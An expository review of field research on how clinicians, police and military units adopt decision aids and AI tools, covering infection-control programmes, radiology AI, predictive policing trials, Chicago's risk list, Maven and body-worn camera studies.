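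Programmes of this kind can disappoint even where there is room for improvement. *Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units* (Meddings, Greene and colleagues, 2020) describes an American programme that chose units with high infection rates but produced no statistically significant reduction in its first two groups.

Matching Michigan also differed from the original in ways that matter under the 2011 explanation. Michigan's units met every six months for a day and a half or two days. Each English group had two training events of a day or less, after which its units never met again, and few staff joined the teleconferences and webinars. A government agency ran the programme, and some staff suspected that it would use their data to shame them. One consultant complained that the programme had been "dumped on top of us from above" and would have preferred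 the same content from a professional body such as the Intensive Care Society. Freidson's theory predicts this preference. The agency had appointed a former president of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine as a leader of the programme, but some staff remained suspicious.

Anyone checking fidelity would have found the English version quite close to the original in its procedures, training topics and data forms, but much less similar in whether units had regular contact with each other and whether a nurse had the power to stop a doctor. Evaluators therefore have to decide which parts of a reform make it work before they can measure how faithfully anyone has copied it.

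### Inside nineteen units

While the programme ran, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units and interviewed 98 staff. Seventeen of the units were taking part, and the researchers grouped these by how much of their practice the staff credited to the programme. One unit had transformed its practice, five had used the programme to boost efforts already under way, and in the other 11 it had made little difference.

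The transformed unit had tried to improve before, with little success. Its staff believed they had no particular problem until they collected the data and found a high infection rate. A young consultant (a senior specialist in the NHS) then built a team of doctors and nurses around the programme. At first he had senior nurses observe insertions, because they would feel confident enough to interrupt. He made sure they watched the consultants too, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. The unit reported that its infection rate fell to zero.

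Staff in the five boosted units had recognised the problem long before the national programme. Their leaders used the programme to ask for resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. In a telephone interview, a senior nurse who had attended the training described it as "merely a hook" for changes staff already wanted. The programme's designers would probably have welcomed this repurposing.

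In the 11 low-impact units, open hostility was less common than apathy, exasperation and bewilderment. Staff saw nothing new in the programme except a recommendation to wear hats and masks, and some doctors thought the evidence for that was poor. In one unit somebody had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". These units responded to the programme mainly, and sometimes only, by collecting data. A senior nurse said that emails from executives demanding the missing figures had sent staff "back to just tick boxing". In this case, management itself had encouraged ritual compliance.

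The low-impact units were not necessarily giving worse care. The observers found consistently good handwashing and routine use of chlorhexidine across all 19 units, including the two outside the programme. But some low-impact units needed to change, and the data didn't always persuade them. Staff could dismiss a high infection rate as unreliable or take a low one as proof that all was well, even if they had counted carelessly.

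Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, rather than afterwards as an audit form, and only two consistently used it that way. Supervision of the doctor by the nurse, so prominent in the explanation of Michigan's success, was therefore rare in England. Yet England reached almost the same infection rate. This counts against the popular story about the checklist and against any claim that the social forces described in Michigan are necessary. Those forces may be one way to get doctors to follow the procedures, while years of government pressure and a growing professional consensus are another.

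Culture, in the sense of habits enforced by senior colleagues, had visible effects in some places. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only gloves for protection, because that was how the consultant did it and consultants could make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. The doctor knew the official procedure, so more training would not have helped. Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how the unit responded to the programme. That fits the transformed unit well, but they had not measured anyone's beliefs beforehand, and a unit where the programme succeeded would tend to look united and well led in hindsight.

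The study has other limitations. The researchers chose the units for variety, so the split of one, five and eleven is a poor guide to the proportions across England. They visited at one point in time and did not audit compliance systematically. Julian Bion, a co-author, was the programme's senior clinical lead and had an interest in blaming its delivery and setting rather than its content. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, based on the same fieldwork, shows that the 98 interviewees included 34 consultants and 28 senior nurses but only eight staff nurses, the people with the least power to stop a consultant.

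### How units counted infections

Both programmes depended on infection rates that hospitals reported themselves. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) examined how the 17 participating units produced these rates. The units had all received the same definitions but applied them differently. The researchers described the variation as "largely artless rather than artful", although many people suspect staff of manipulating such figures.

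*What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains how differences in diagnosis and testing affected the infection rates that hospital units reported. The programme accepted two definitions of a central-line infection. Under the stricter one, a laboratory had to find the same microbe in blood from the line and in a second sample from elsewhere in the body. Many English laboratories were not equipped for this, so most reports relied on the looser definition, which required one positive sample and a doctor's judgment that the line was the source. Doctors differed in how readily they treated a suspected infection and how many samples they sent to the laboratory. A unit that tests more often will generally find more infections, so it can appear more dangerous than a less careful unit.

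Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out low-risk patients, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual cases, such as patients with several lines after complex surgery. These choices can change a unit's infection rate without any change in care. For example, a hypothetical unit with 2 infections in 1,000 catheter-days has a rate of 2.0. If it excludes 200 low-risk days with no infections, the rate rises to 2 ÷ 800 × 1,000 = 2.5. If it instead excludes 100 days of complex care that included one of the infections, the rate falls to 1 ÷ 900 × 1,000 = 1.1.

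The direction of these changes is good evidence against gaming, because staff who wanted their unit to look better would not leave out its safest patients and make its rate look worse. The fieldwork can't rule out deliberate manipulation, since staff who were falsifying figures would presumably have hidden it from a visiting researcher. But it revealed enough ordinary causes to explain much of the variation without assuming bad faith.

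A unit that counts infections the same way every month can track its own progress, even if other units count differently. Dixon-Woods advised against comparing units or attaching money to their results unless hospitals collect their data in the same way. The same caution applies to comparing how often wards override a decision aid, since one ward may log a changed prescription as an override and another as a correction. England later set up a standardised national surveillance system, described in *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, partly in response to these inconsistencies.

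### Mindlines in general practice

The junior doctor with only a pair of gloves had learned what to do from a consultant, not from a guideline. John Gabbay and Andrée le May (2004) found that family doctors also learn largely from colleagues, though in a much friendlier setting. For *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"*, they observed an English general practice for about two years, then checked their findings in a second practice. The doctors and nurses hardly ever consulted research or written guidelines while deciding what to do. They relied on what Gabbay and le May called mindlines, guidelines they carried in their heads and continually reinforced with their colleagues.

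Mindlines came partly from brief reading, but mostly from experience and conversations with partners, respected specialists, patients and drug company representatives. Doctors adjusted them over coffee or in practice meetings, often by comparing how each would handle a difficult case. A mindline is therefore craft knowledge that a group shares. It can include good evidence, if a trusted colleague has read the research and passed it on, but it can also include claims that drug company representatives made to sell their products.

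This explains how a doctor can ignore a guideline without opposing it. The doctor may never open the document and still do most of what it recommends, having learned it from other people. English intensive care units had picked up the infection procedures in a broadly similar way before Matching Michigan began, although official pressure played a larger part there. Waddington's warning about police talk also applies to doctors' survey answers, since a doctor may sincerely believe that evidence guides each decision and still not consult the guideline.

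A study of two general practices can't show how common the habit is or whether it harms patients. Gabbay and le May also did their research before doctors had AI systems that could summarise a guideline during a consultation. Such a system saves doctors the effort of looking things up, but it doesn't tell them what respected colleagues think of the advice, which was a large part of what they learned by talking to those colleagues.

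### Radiologists and an opaque second opinion

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina report fieldwork in a large American hospital where radiologists in three departments used AI tools. One department looked for breast cancer, another for lung cancer, and the third estimated children's bone age, a measure of how far the skeleton has matured. When radiologists disagreed with a tool, they could not get reasons for its result, as they could from a colleague.

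In all three departments, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation. This made radiologists less certain. They had to decide whether they had missed something or the tool was wrong, usually with many more images waiting.

Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgments. They had developed what the researchers called "AI interrogation practices", which were ways of questioning an unexpected result so that they could relate it to their own reading of the scan. Radiologists in the other two departments developed no such practices and did not incorporate the AI's results into their decisions.

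These doctors shared a profession and a hospital, so neither a general resistance among radiologists nor the hospital's management can easily explain the difference. It seems to depend on whether a department found a workable way to investigate disagreements. But the three departments also had different tools and tasks. A radiologist can look again at the spot where a tool unexpectedly marks a lung scan, but an unexpected bone age is a single number and offers much less to examine. The lung radiologists may simply have had the tool that was easiest to question. Clinicians can follow guidance to treat an AI's output as one input among several only if they have some way to weigh it, and in two of these departments they apparently did not.

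The fieldwork also did not establish whether the lung patients received more accurate diagnoses. Measuring results usually requires records from many more cases than an observer can watch. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used such records in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid to detect growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the aid in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

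Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who had grown used to the aid searched less well without it. If so, over-reliance can harm patients even when the aid is switched off, and guidance that covers only how to treat its output will not prevent that harm. But the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors would miss more growths too. A few weeks of fieldwork in the examination rooms might have shown whether doctors were searching differently or just had less time, although it would have covered too few patients to detect a fall of six percentage points.

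## Observation in police forces and military units

Researchers in Philadelphia rode in patrol cars with officers who were trying out crime-prediction software, and used records to count the crimes in the places where it sent them. Such software uses past crime records to forecast where offences are most likely during the coming shift, so that commanders can send patrols there first. Patrol officers already make that judgment themselves, and many regard it as a large part of their skill.

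### The Philadelphia experiment

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly divided 20 of the city's police districts into four groups of five. Control districts patrolled as usual, without access to the software. In "awareness" districts, officers learned at roll call where the predicted areas were, and supervisors asked them to concentrate there when they could. The other two groups did the same but also assigned one car to the predicted areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other.

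For every shift, the software, HunchLab, picked three squares in each district, each 500 feet across, little more than a city block. The first phase targeted property crime from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. over three months in the summer of 2015. After a new random draw, the second phase targeted violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. between November and January.

Property crime in and around the predicted squares was 31 per cent lower in the marked-car districts than in the control districts. It did not fall in the awareness or unmarked-car districts. Violent crime did not fall in any group and was 56 per cent higher in the awareness districts. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 31 per cent difference had a p-value of 0.21, and the conventional threshold is 0.05.

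Crime was too rare in such small areas for the trial to settle much. In the control districts, the squares and the blocks around them had only 24 violent crimes in three months, so a few more could produce a large percentage increase. In the squares alone, property crimes occurred on 3.3 per cent of shifts in the control districts and 1.3 per cent in the marked-car districts. Each group covered five districts for 90 days, so those percentages amount to 15 shifts and 6 shifts.

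Taylor and Ratcliffe, in *Was the pope to blame*, calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting even that 60 per cent cut. Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia had limited how long the experiment could run, but doubling its length would hardly have helped. Of the design changes they tried, only making the target areas about fifteen times larger would have been enough by itself. The results therefore don't show whether the tool is useful. An earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, also had too little crime to give a clear answer.

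Officers had the same difficulty judging the tool as the statisticians did. At the crime rate in the control districts, a car assigned to three squares would go 30 shifts, or six weeks of full-time work, between days with a reported property crime in them. In those districts, the forecast squares and surrounding blocks covered about 7 per cent of the land and had 14 per cent of the property crime, twice the share expected from a random choice of land, but nobody in a patrol car could notice such a difference. Ratcliffe and colleagues had also handicapped the software by requiring three squares in every district, however quiet, and by adding a little randomness because officers in another city had found returning to the same place boring.

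Officers followed the patrol plan moderately well at best. The cars had no location tracking, so observers on 101 ride-alongs recorded what officers were doing every 15 minutes. The share of observed cars patrolling the target areas was half or more for less than four hours of the eight-hour shift. Officers probably patrolled these areas less when no researcher was in the car. Some of the lost time had ordinary causes, such as arrests and car breakdowns. Nobody rode along in the awareness districts, so the lack of any effect there could mean that officers ignored the briefing or that occasionally passing through a square does not prevent crime.

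### What officers said on patrol

In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher report that many officers and supervisors told the observers they thought the software was inaccurate. Two officers complained that a recent killing had happened a block outside their square and that the square had not moved since. They expected retaliation nearby, and research on shootings supports that expectation. HunchLab could account for crimes from the previous few days, but the officers could not see whether it had.

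Other officers considered HunchLab's accuracy irrelevant because they thought that nobody could predict crime with a computer. One officer told a researcher that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Yet the same department readily used computerised crime maps drawn from the same records. A crime map shows where offences have happened and lets the officer work out what will happen next, whereas HunchLab made the prediction itself. Abbott expected professions to guard this kind of inference, and constables seem to have done so too.

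Steve Herbert's concept of normative orders helps explain why officers assigned to a square could feel they were letting colleagues down. Herbert, who had observed patrol officers in Los Angeles, defined a normative order as a set of rules and practices built around one shared value. He identified six, and Ratcliffe and colleagues found three of them in conflict. Bureaucratic control determines which places and incidents an officer is responsible for. Safety requires officers to protect their own and others' lives. Competence means doing what colleagues recognise as a good job, which includes handling a fair share of the work.

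An officer who stayed in the squares satisfied bureaucratic control. But the department had taken the car from ordinary patrol without replacing it, so fewer crews had to cover calls in the rest of the district. The officer could hear those calls on the radio, some of them about guns and knives, while driving round a few quiet blocks. Staying in the squares meant leaving the work to others, which violated the order of competence, and perhaps leaving a colleague without help, which violated the order of safety. One observer described a crew that grew angrier with each call it could not attend.

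The instructions allowed officers to leave the squares when a colleague asked for backup, but many did not understand this early in the experiment. Part of the conflict with safety therefore came from poor communication, which a clearer briefing could have fixed without changing anyone's values.

Officers often blamed a lack of resources. One said the project "wouldn't be so bad" if the district had the staff and cars it needed, and a supervisor was still waiting for the cars and overtime that headquarters had promised. Another officer got into the car with ten calls already waiting. Lipsky would have expected this from people with more work than time. Culture and workload are hard to separate here, since a norm of taking a fair share of calls causes little trouble when there are enough crews to answer them. Herbert's framework is still more useful than a general claim that police resist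 change, because it identifies which obligation the tool conflicts with and therefore what to change. But the researchers applied it to notes they already had and did not use it to predict which officers would object.

Some officers liked being assigned to the squares. One, who had worked in her district for several years, was surprised at how many of its streets she had never patrolled before. Although one crew saw the quiet squares as a waste of time, other officers used the quiet to talk to residents and pick up information about recent crimes. They valued the tool for increasing their craft knowledge, which its designers had not built it to do. It could provide this benefit even if its forecasts were poor.

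Waddington's distinction between what officers say and what they do also applies here. Crews cursed the project but spent a good part of the shift in the squares, at least while they were being observed. The published figures combine all the cars, so they can't show whether the officers who complained most patrolled least.

### "I know where the crime's occurring"

Philadelphia officers repeatedly told the researchers to ask them where to put the squares. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017), which draws on two and a half years of fieldwork with the Los Angeles police, reports the same objection from officers there. A captain recalled that patrol officers would typically say they had worked an area for ten years and already knew there was always crime at a particular intersection.

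This was a manager's summary of what subordinates say, so it is weak evidence about how they patrol. Direct testimony was harder to get. According to a book review on the LSE Impact Blog (2020), Brayne gained access through a senior officer's approval, and sworn officers were more guarded in formal interviews than civilian analysts.

Officers may well know the worst corners already, in which case a tool that only lists those corners adds nothing. But the officer who discovered new streets in her own district shows that experience can have gaps. Taylor and Ratcliffe also cite a trial in which a prediction program captured nearly twice as much crime for the area covered as police analysts did. Analysts are not patrol officers, though, and nobody in Philadelphia ran the obvious test of the officers' claim, which was to let them choose their own squares and compare the results.

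For *The 'uberization of policing'*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 people in four UK police organisations, including front-line officers, analysts and software developers. Many distrusted crime forecasts because they knew how the police had produced the data. Officers decide whether to record an offence or let somebody off with a warning, and how to classify what they record. Young black men are overrepresented in stop-and-search records because officers stop them disproportionately often. Forecasts also make "hotspots get hotter", as one officer put it, because extra patrols sent to an area record more offences there, which makes the next forecast more likely to send them back.

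These doubts count as algorithm aversion only if the forecasts were more reliable than the officers' own choices, which nobody had established. The officers understood a weakness in the tool that its salespeople played down. Many of them preferred to leave more to officers' discretion, but that discretion had produced the records in the first place. If those records are biased because of whom officers chose to stop, the same officers' intuition about where to patrol could well be biased in the same way.

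Senior officers anticipated some reluctance. One chief inspector, who complained that officers liked to drive on the main roads and missed trouble in the side streets, wanted a phone app that would direct them to a predicted area and award points for going there. Scores would be published and the highest scorers recognised. Some sceptics responded that they would switch the app on but seldom follow it. This would be ritual compliance, and a force that recorded only whether the app was running would count it as success. However, Sandhu and Fussey did not analyse any observations of patrols, so it is unclear how many officers did as they said.

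In other British trials, problems with the rollout are enough to explain the failure. Marciniak's *Infrastructure shortcuts* describes a project in West Yorkshire where the maps failed to update, and officers then grew sceptical and hardly used them. Officers have reason to ignore an out-of-date map whatever their culture. Other trials ended when the money for extra patrols ran out. In both situations, the organisation failed to provide what the reform needed, and the beliefs of front-line officers would have made little difference.

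### Patrols that managers could not track

German and Swiss police forces used a program called PRECOBS to identify burglaries that professional offenders were likely to follow with others nearby. When it raised an alert, patrol officers received a handout with a map of the area at risk. For *Criminal Futures* (2021), Egbert and Leese spent three years studying how the forces used the program. Managers had almost no way to tell whether officers went to the mapped areas, because data protection law and opposition from police unions ruled out tracking patrol cars. One interviewee suspected that some officers "put the handout in their back-pocket and forget about it".

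Almost all the patrol officers told Egbert and Leese that they tried to visit the areas when they had time. These assurances are as hard to check as their managers' suspicions. The officers had an obvious reason to give the approved answer, but even a willing crew could be too busy to go, because emergency calls took priority over the alerts.

A senior officer said that a crew stopping cars on a main road on a Friday night might catch three drunk drivers and bring back three driving licences. A crew that spends the same three hours in a residential area may prevent a burglary, but it can't prove it and has nothing to report to its supervisor. These incentives would discourage prevention even if every officer believed in the forecasts. Interviewees also described police work as hunting, and waiting in an empty street doesn't feel like hunting. The rewards and the culture pushed officers in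 the same direction, so these interviews can't show which mattered more. To find out, a force could credit officers for time spent in alert areas and see whether they went there more often.

Most forces tried to persuade officers by explaining the program at staff events and in internal campaigns. A senior officer thought sceptical colleagues would not patrol an area unless they understood why it was risky. This is close to what May and Finch call coherence. But because nobody could track the cars, the forces could not establish whether the explanations changed where officers went.

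The alerts could also make officers more suspicious than the forecast justified. Officers said that in alert areas they drove more slowly, wound down the windows to listen, and paid more attention to small details. Some singled out cars with Eastern European number plates, although they also did this on ordinary patrols. Police departments debated whether an alert alone allowed them to check people, and those interviewed concluded that it did not. A forecast about a neighbourhood contains no evidence about any particular driver in it, so an officer who treats it as a reason to stop someone is relying on it too much, even if the forecast is accurate.

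### Dutch officers who replaced the predictions

In the Swiss station that Egbert and Leese describe, an officer checked each alert before sending it out and could dismiss it. He rejected one because the burglary looked like the result of a relationship problem rather than the work of professionals. The Dutch police also had people between the software and the patrols, who gradually came to do much of the predicting themselves.

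*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on a 31-month study of these intelligence officers. The police's own data scientists had built a system that divided the country into small squares and estimated the chance of crimes such as burglary in each. Police managers were supposed to use the results to deploy their staff, but they found the system foreign and left it to the intelligence officers.

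At first the intelligence officers mostly passed the predictions on. Managers wanted to know what to do about a coloured square on a map, so the officers began looking for explanations in other police databases. They could not find out why the system had marked a particular square. Over time they started to filter the predictions, and eventually substituted their own judgment about where police should go. Managers still thought the advice came from an advanced system, and some became more convinced that algorithms were better than human expertise.

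The intelligence officers had already overridden the software before their recommendations reached police managers, so the managers were relying on colleagues' craft knowledge without realising it. An evaluator who compared those recommendations with where patrols went might have found excellent compliance and wrongly concluded that the police trusted the algorithm. Whether the overrides harmed anybody depends on whether the intelligence officers chose better places than the software did, which the fieldwork was not designed to measure.

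The intelligence officers replaced the predictions because they wanted to give managers something useful, so hostility to technology is a poor explanation. The system's opacity mattered, but it was partly due to how the work was organised. The model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a weight, with 47 factors. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year. More contact might have answered some of the officers' questions, although even the data scientists could not easily explain an individual prediction. The lung radiologists in the previous section could go back to the image itself, but the intelligence officers had only a square on a map, with nothing comparable to examine.

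### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

Few independent researchers have observed military units using decision aids. The systems and the intelligence they process are often secret. A researcher usually needs a commander's permission, and perhaps a security clearance, to observe a unit, and may have to submit the findings for review before publishing them. The most important use happens in war, where an observer could be in danger or in the way. Researchers have therefore relied more on experiments with soldiers, and most accounts of real units come from people the armed forces chose to admit.

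The best-documented case is the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which successfully adopted the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how it did so. Maven uses algorithms to find possible targets in satellite images and other data, and helps staff pass them to the units that can strike. In 2020 the corps's commander, Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to the defence news site C4ISRNET.

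The corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. In each exercise, soldiers used the software and told the developers what was wrong with it, and the developers changed it before the next one. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a pressure group, says the time needed to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute.

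Philadelphia's officers had none of these advantages. They used a finished product for three months at a time, could not alter it, and had calls waiting while they used it. The corps had years to practise, a commander who wanted the system to work, and exercises in which staff could concentrate on it. Its users could also see the benefit in their own work. Soldiers' feedback may have been the decisive difference, and Probasco gives it a large role, but a single case can't separate its effect from that of the commander's enthusiasm or the protected time.

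Probasco set out to balance familiar complaints about military procurement with a positive example, and CSET has described its work on the subject as a joint project with the corps. That gave the researchers access that outsiders rarely get, but the corps had an interest in what they reported. The headline figure measures only speed, not whether the targets were correct, how often soldiers rejected one, or whether they felt able to.

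Speed could even make rejection less likely. According to C4ISRNET, CSET's report describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person considering all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and twenty officers sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision. Many tactical decisions are routine and need no more time than that, but the Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a strike on a doubtful target could take much longer to assess.

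In April 2026, CSET noted that the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it an established place in military planning and budgets. More units will now receive a system they did not help to design. Their experience would be a better test of whether soldiers accept Maven because it is useful or because its first users shaped it to their own needs.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served as a US Navy reserve officer, came closer to traditional fieldwork in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). As a member of the organisation, he had access that most researchers lack. He deployed to Anbar province in Iraq in 2007 with a special operations task force and studied how the task force used databases, maps and briefing software to decide what to do next. These tools organised information for the staff but, unlike Maven, did not recommend targets.

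The task force used its technology willingly, but its members valued raids above the slower work of building relations with local tribes, so they gathered far more information about people they might capture than about tribal politics. When they consulted their systems, they found plenty of reasons for another raid. This resembles the British officers' complaint about hotspots, except that the data reflected the unit's preferences rather than past patrols. Lindsay was a participant and studied only one unit, so another observer might have given its culture less weight. Still, his account suggests that even when a unit uses a tool constantly and competently, its culture can determine what the tool can show.

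## Field trials of tools in everyday use

Lindsay could observe a task force using its databases, but could not observe what the same unit would have achieved without them. A field trial provides that comparison. Researchers introduce a tool in some police districts, on some shifts or for some patients, but not others, and compare the number of crimes or deaths while staff do their ordinary work. If the two groups have similar results, the cause may be tool failure, implementation failure or a study too small to detect a difference.

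### Intention-to-treat analysis

Most researchers who run such trials use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as originally assigned, whether or not staff used the tool. Judging a tool only by the cases in which staff chose to use it would be a serious error, because those cases are rarely typical.

Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 1,000 operations to a new checklist and 1,000 to usual care. Each group has 200 emergencies, in which 10 per cent of patients die, and 800 planned operations, in which 1 per cent die. The checklist does not affect deaths, and teams skip it in emergencies. Each group has 20 + 8 = 28 deaths, so an intention-to-treat comparison correctly shows no effect. If the researchers instead compare only the operations where teams used the checklist with the whole usual-care group, the death rates are 1 per cent and 2.8 per cent, and the checklist appears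 to prevent almost two-thirds of deaths.

The drawback is that the result mixes the tool with its use. Suppose the checklist does halve deaths when teams use it, but they still skip it in emergencies. It saves four patients, and total deaths fall from 28 to 24, a cut of 14 per cent. That is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to issue the checklist to these teams, but it badly understates what the checklist does for a patient whose team uses it. Researchers who know how often teams used it can correct for this:

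4 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations ÷ 0.8 = 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations with the checklist

The correction works only if nobody in the usual-care group used the checklist and if assignment to the checklist changed nothing except whether people used it. It also requires a reliable record of use, which few of the trials below had. It can't show what the checklist would do in emergencies, since nobody tried it there.

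### Prediction maps in Shreveport

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomly chose three districts to receive maps of predicted property crime, while three others kept their ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups over the seven-month trial.

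The department followed the prediction half of the plan closely. Its analysts divided the districts into 400-foot squares, estimated each square's risk for the coming month, and delivered the maps throughout the trial. From the third month, after discussions with officers, they added recent crimes, suspicious activity and police stops to the maps.

The other half of the plan, on what officers should do in the squares, largely failed. Commanders were supposed to agree on it at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place, and the project team had no authority to tell commanders how to use the maps. The command in charge of two of the districts picked officers with suitable skills and freed them from answering calls. These officers stopped people for minor offences, asked about local burglaries and questioned neighbours after a crime. The command in charge of the third district took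 any officer who volunteered, had them answer calls as well, and concentrated on drugs and truancy.

Overtime on the project fell from more than 1,100 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 in the last four. The more active command lost people to holidays, illness and injury. In the third district, some officers felt that the work hurt their arrest figures and that driving to another square to ask questions wasted time and fuel. Other overtime was more attractive, and few of the available cars had air conditioning for the Louisiana summer. Most of these reasons concern workload and incentives, and all of them could arise without a hostile culture.

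One result looks more encouraging. Over the first four months, property crime in the more active command's districts fell by 35 per cent relative to their comparison districts. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), a summary by the Justice Department agency that funded the trial, reports that effort declined in the last three months and crime rose again. But RAND's figures show effort falling a month earlier. Hours in those two districts dropped from 883 in August to 364 in September, yet September had their largest relative reduction in crime. Patrols may have a delayed effect, or the reduction may have been due to chance, since there had been differences this large between the two groups of districts several times in the previous five years. Police also increased special patrols in the comparison districts in the last two months, partly to prevent thefts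 of holiday presents.

RAND calculated that the trial had only a 10 to 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power), when researchers normally want at least 80 per cent. Crime would have had to fall by about 30 per cent for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

The tool was probably weak too. The model marked a square red when it put the chance of a property crime there within the month at 60 per cent or more. When the department checked the model against the second half of 2011, the actual figure was 25 per cent. The red squares also hardly changed from month to month, and officers looking at a new map remarked that they already knew where the hot spots were. Even with a flawless rollout, patrols might have gone to much the same places that an ordinary crime map would have shown.

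A trial in Los Angeles, reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), avoided some of these difficulties. It randomised days instead of districts. Every day an algorithm and a crime analyst each drew up a map, and patrols received one of the two at random. The maps looked the same, and nobody in the divisions knew that there were two kinds. Officers who distrusted computers therefore could not treat the algorithm's map differently, so the trial could measure the quality of the predictions separately from the tool's reputation.

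On days with the algorithm's maps, more patrol time in the marked squares was associated with less crime, with an average reduction of 7.4 per cent. With the analysts' maps, the reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The trial did not randomise patrol time, however. Officers went to the squares when they were free, and they are probably freer on days with less crime, so patrols could appear to prevent crime even if they did nothing. That bias should affect both kinds of map, so the difference between them is more informative than the 7.4 per cent. Five of the seven researchers held stock in PredPol, a company that sold such predictions, and two of them had founded it.

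### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013 Chicago's district commanders received the names of 426 people whom the police considered at especially high risk of being murdered. The names came largely from a model that counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with one of that victim's associates. Morris (2016) reports in the *Fortune* article *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* that the original idea was for social workers to reach these people before they became involved in violence.

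The police would not randomise the list, so *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people on it with people who had similar risk scores, ages and arrest records but were not listed. The intention-to-treat analysis counted everyone on the list, whatever the police did about them. Over the next year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this result depends on only nine people.

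Most people on the list received little that could be called a prevention programme. This was mostly a failure of implementation, and commanders had very little to implement. They typically told officers to visit the people on the list, or to make contact if they noticed them. More than two-thirds of commanders' 48 presentations at management meetings did not mention the list. In one of the 22 districts, the commander and a worker from a non-profit organisation visited people to warn them of their risk and connect them with services.

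The police explained the extra arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This fits the finding that more frequent contact with the police did not account for the arrests, but nobody measured how often officers did this. The people on the list may also have been more dangerous than the comparison group in ways their records did not show. Even after matching, their average risk score was 269, against 209 for the comparison group, and Saunders and colleagues had to adjust for the gap statistically.

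If officers did use the list to find suspects, they departed from its original purpose, but not clearly from their orders. At management meetings, executives suggested looking for ways to detain people on the list for longer. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) shows that confusion about the list's purpose persisted in later versions. Several staff, including a bureau chief, thought the scores were only for guiding referrals to a social services programme, but written orders also allowed commanders to consider them when selecting people for tougher prosecution. Any sworn officer could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how they used them. One commander guessed that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members, when the database identified only 16 per cent as members. The police ended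 the risk-scoring programme in November 2019.

A better prevention programme could not have changed the citywide result. Only three of the 405 people murdered in the year after the list appeared were on it. If the police had prevented all three murders, Chicago would have had 402, a difference too small to detect in citywide figures.

### Body-worn cameras and officers' discretion

Police forces bought body-worn cameras largely to reduce the use of force, on the theory that officers and suspects behave better when they know a camera is running. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined ten trials in eight forces with 2,122 officers. The researchers randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter, apart from a few agreed exceptions, and tell people they were recording.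 On average the cameras made no difference to the use of force, but the results varied widely between sites.

In a companion paper, *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) sorted the sites by how closely officers had kept to these rules. At three sites, officers had no discretion over recording, and force was 37 per cent lower on camera shifts. At three others, officers left the cameras off on control shifts, as instructed, but chose when to record on camera shifts, and force was 71 per cent higher on those shifts. At the remaining four sites, officers broke the rules on both kinds of shift, and force did not differ between them.

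The overall average was an intention-to-treat result that masked effects in opposite directions. Sorting the sites afterwards is less risky than comparing individual officers who did and did not record, because each site still has its own randomly assigned shifts. But nobody randomly assigned discretion to the sites, and a force that can get its officers to record everything may also supervise them better in other ways. Two of the three compliant sites had only 23 and 22 front-line officers, and their matching populations and shift patterns suggest that they belong to the same force.

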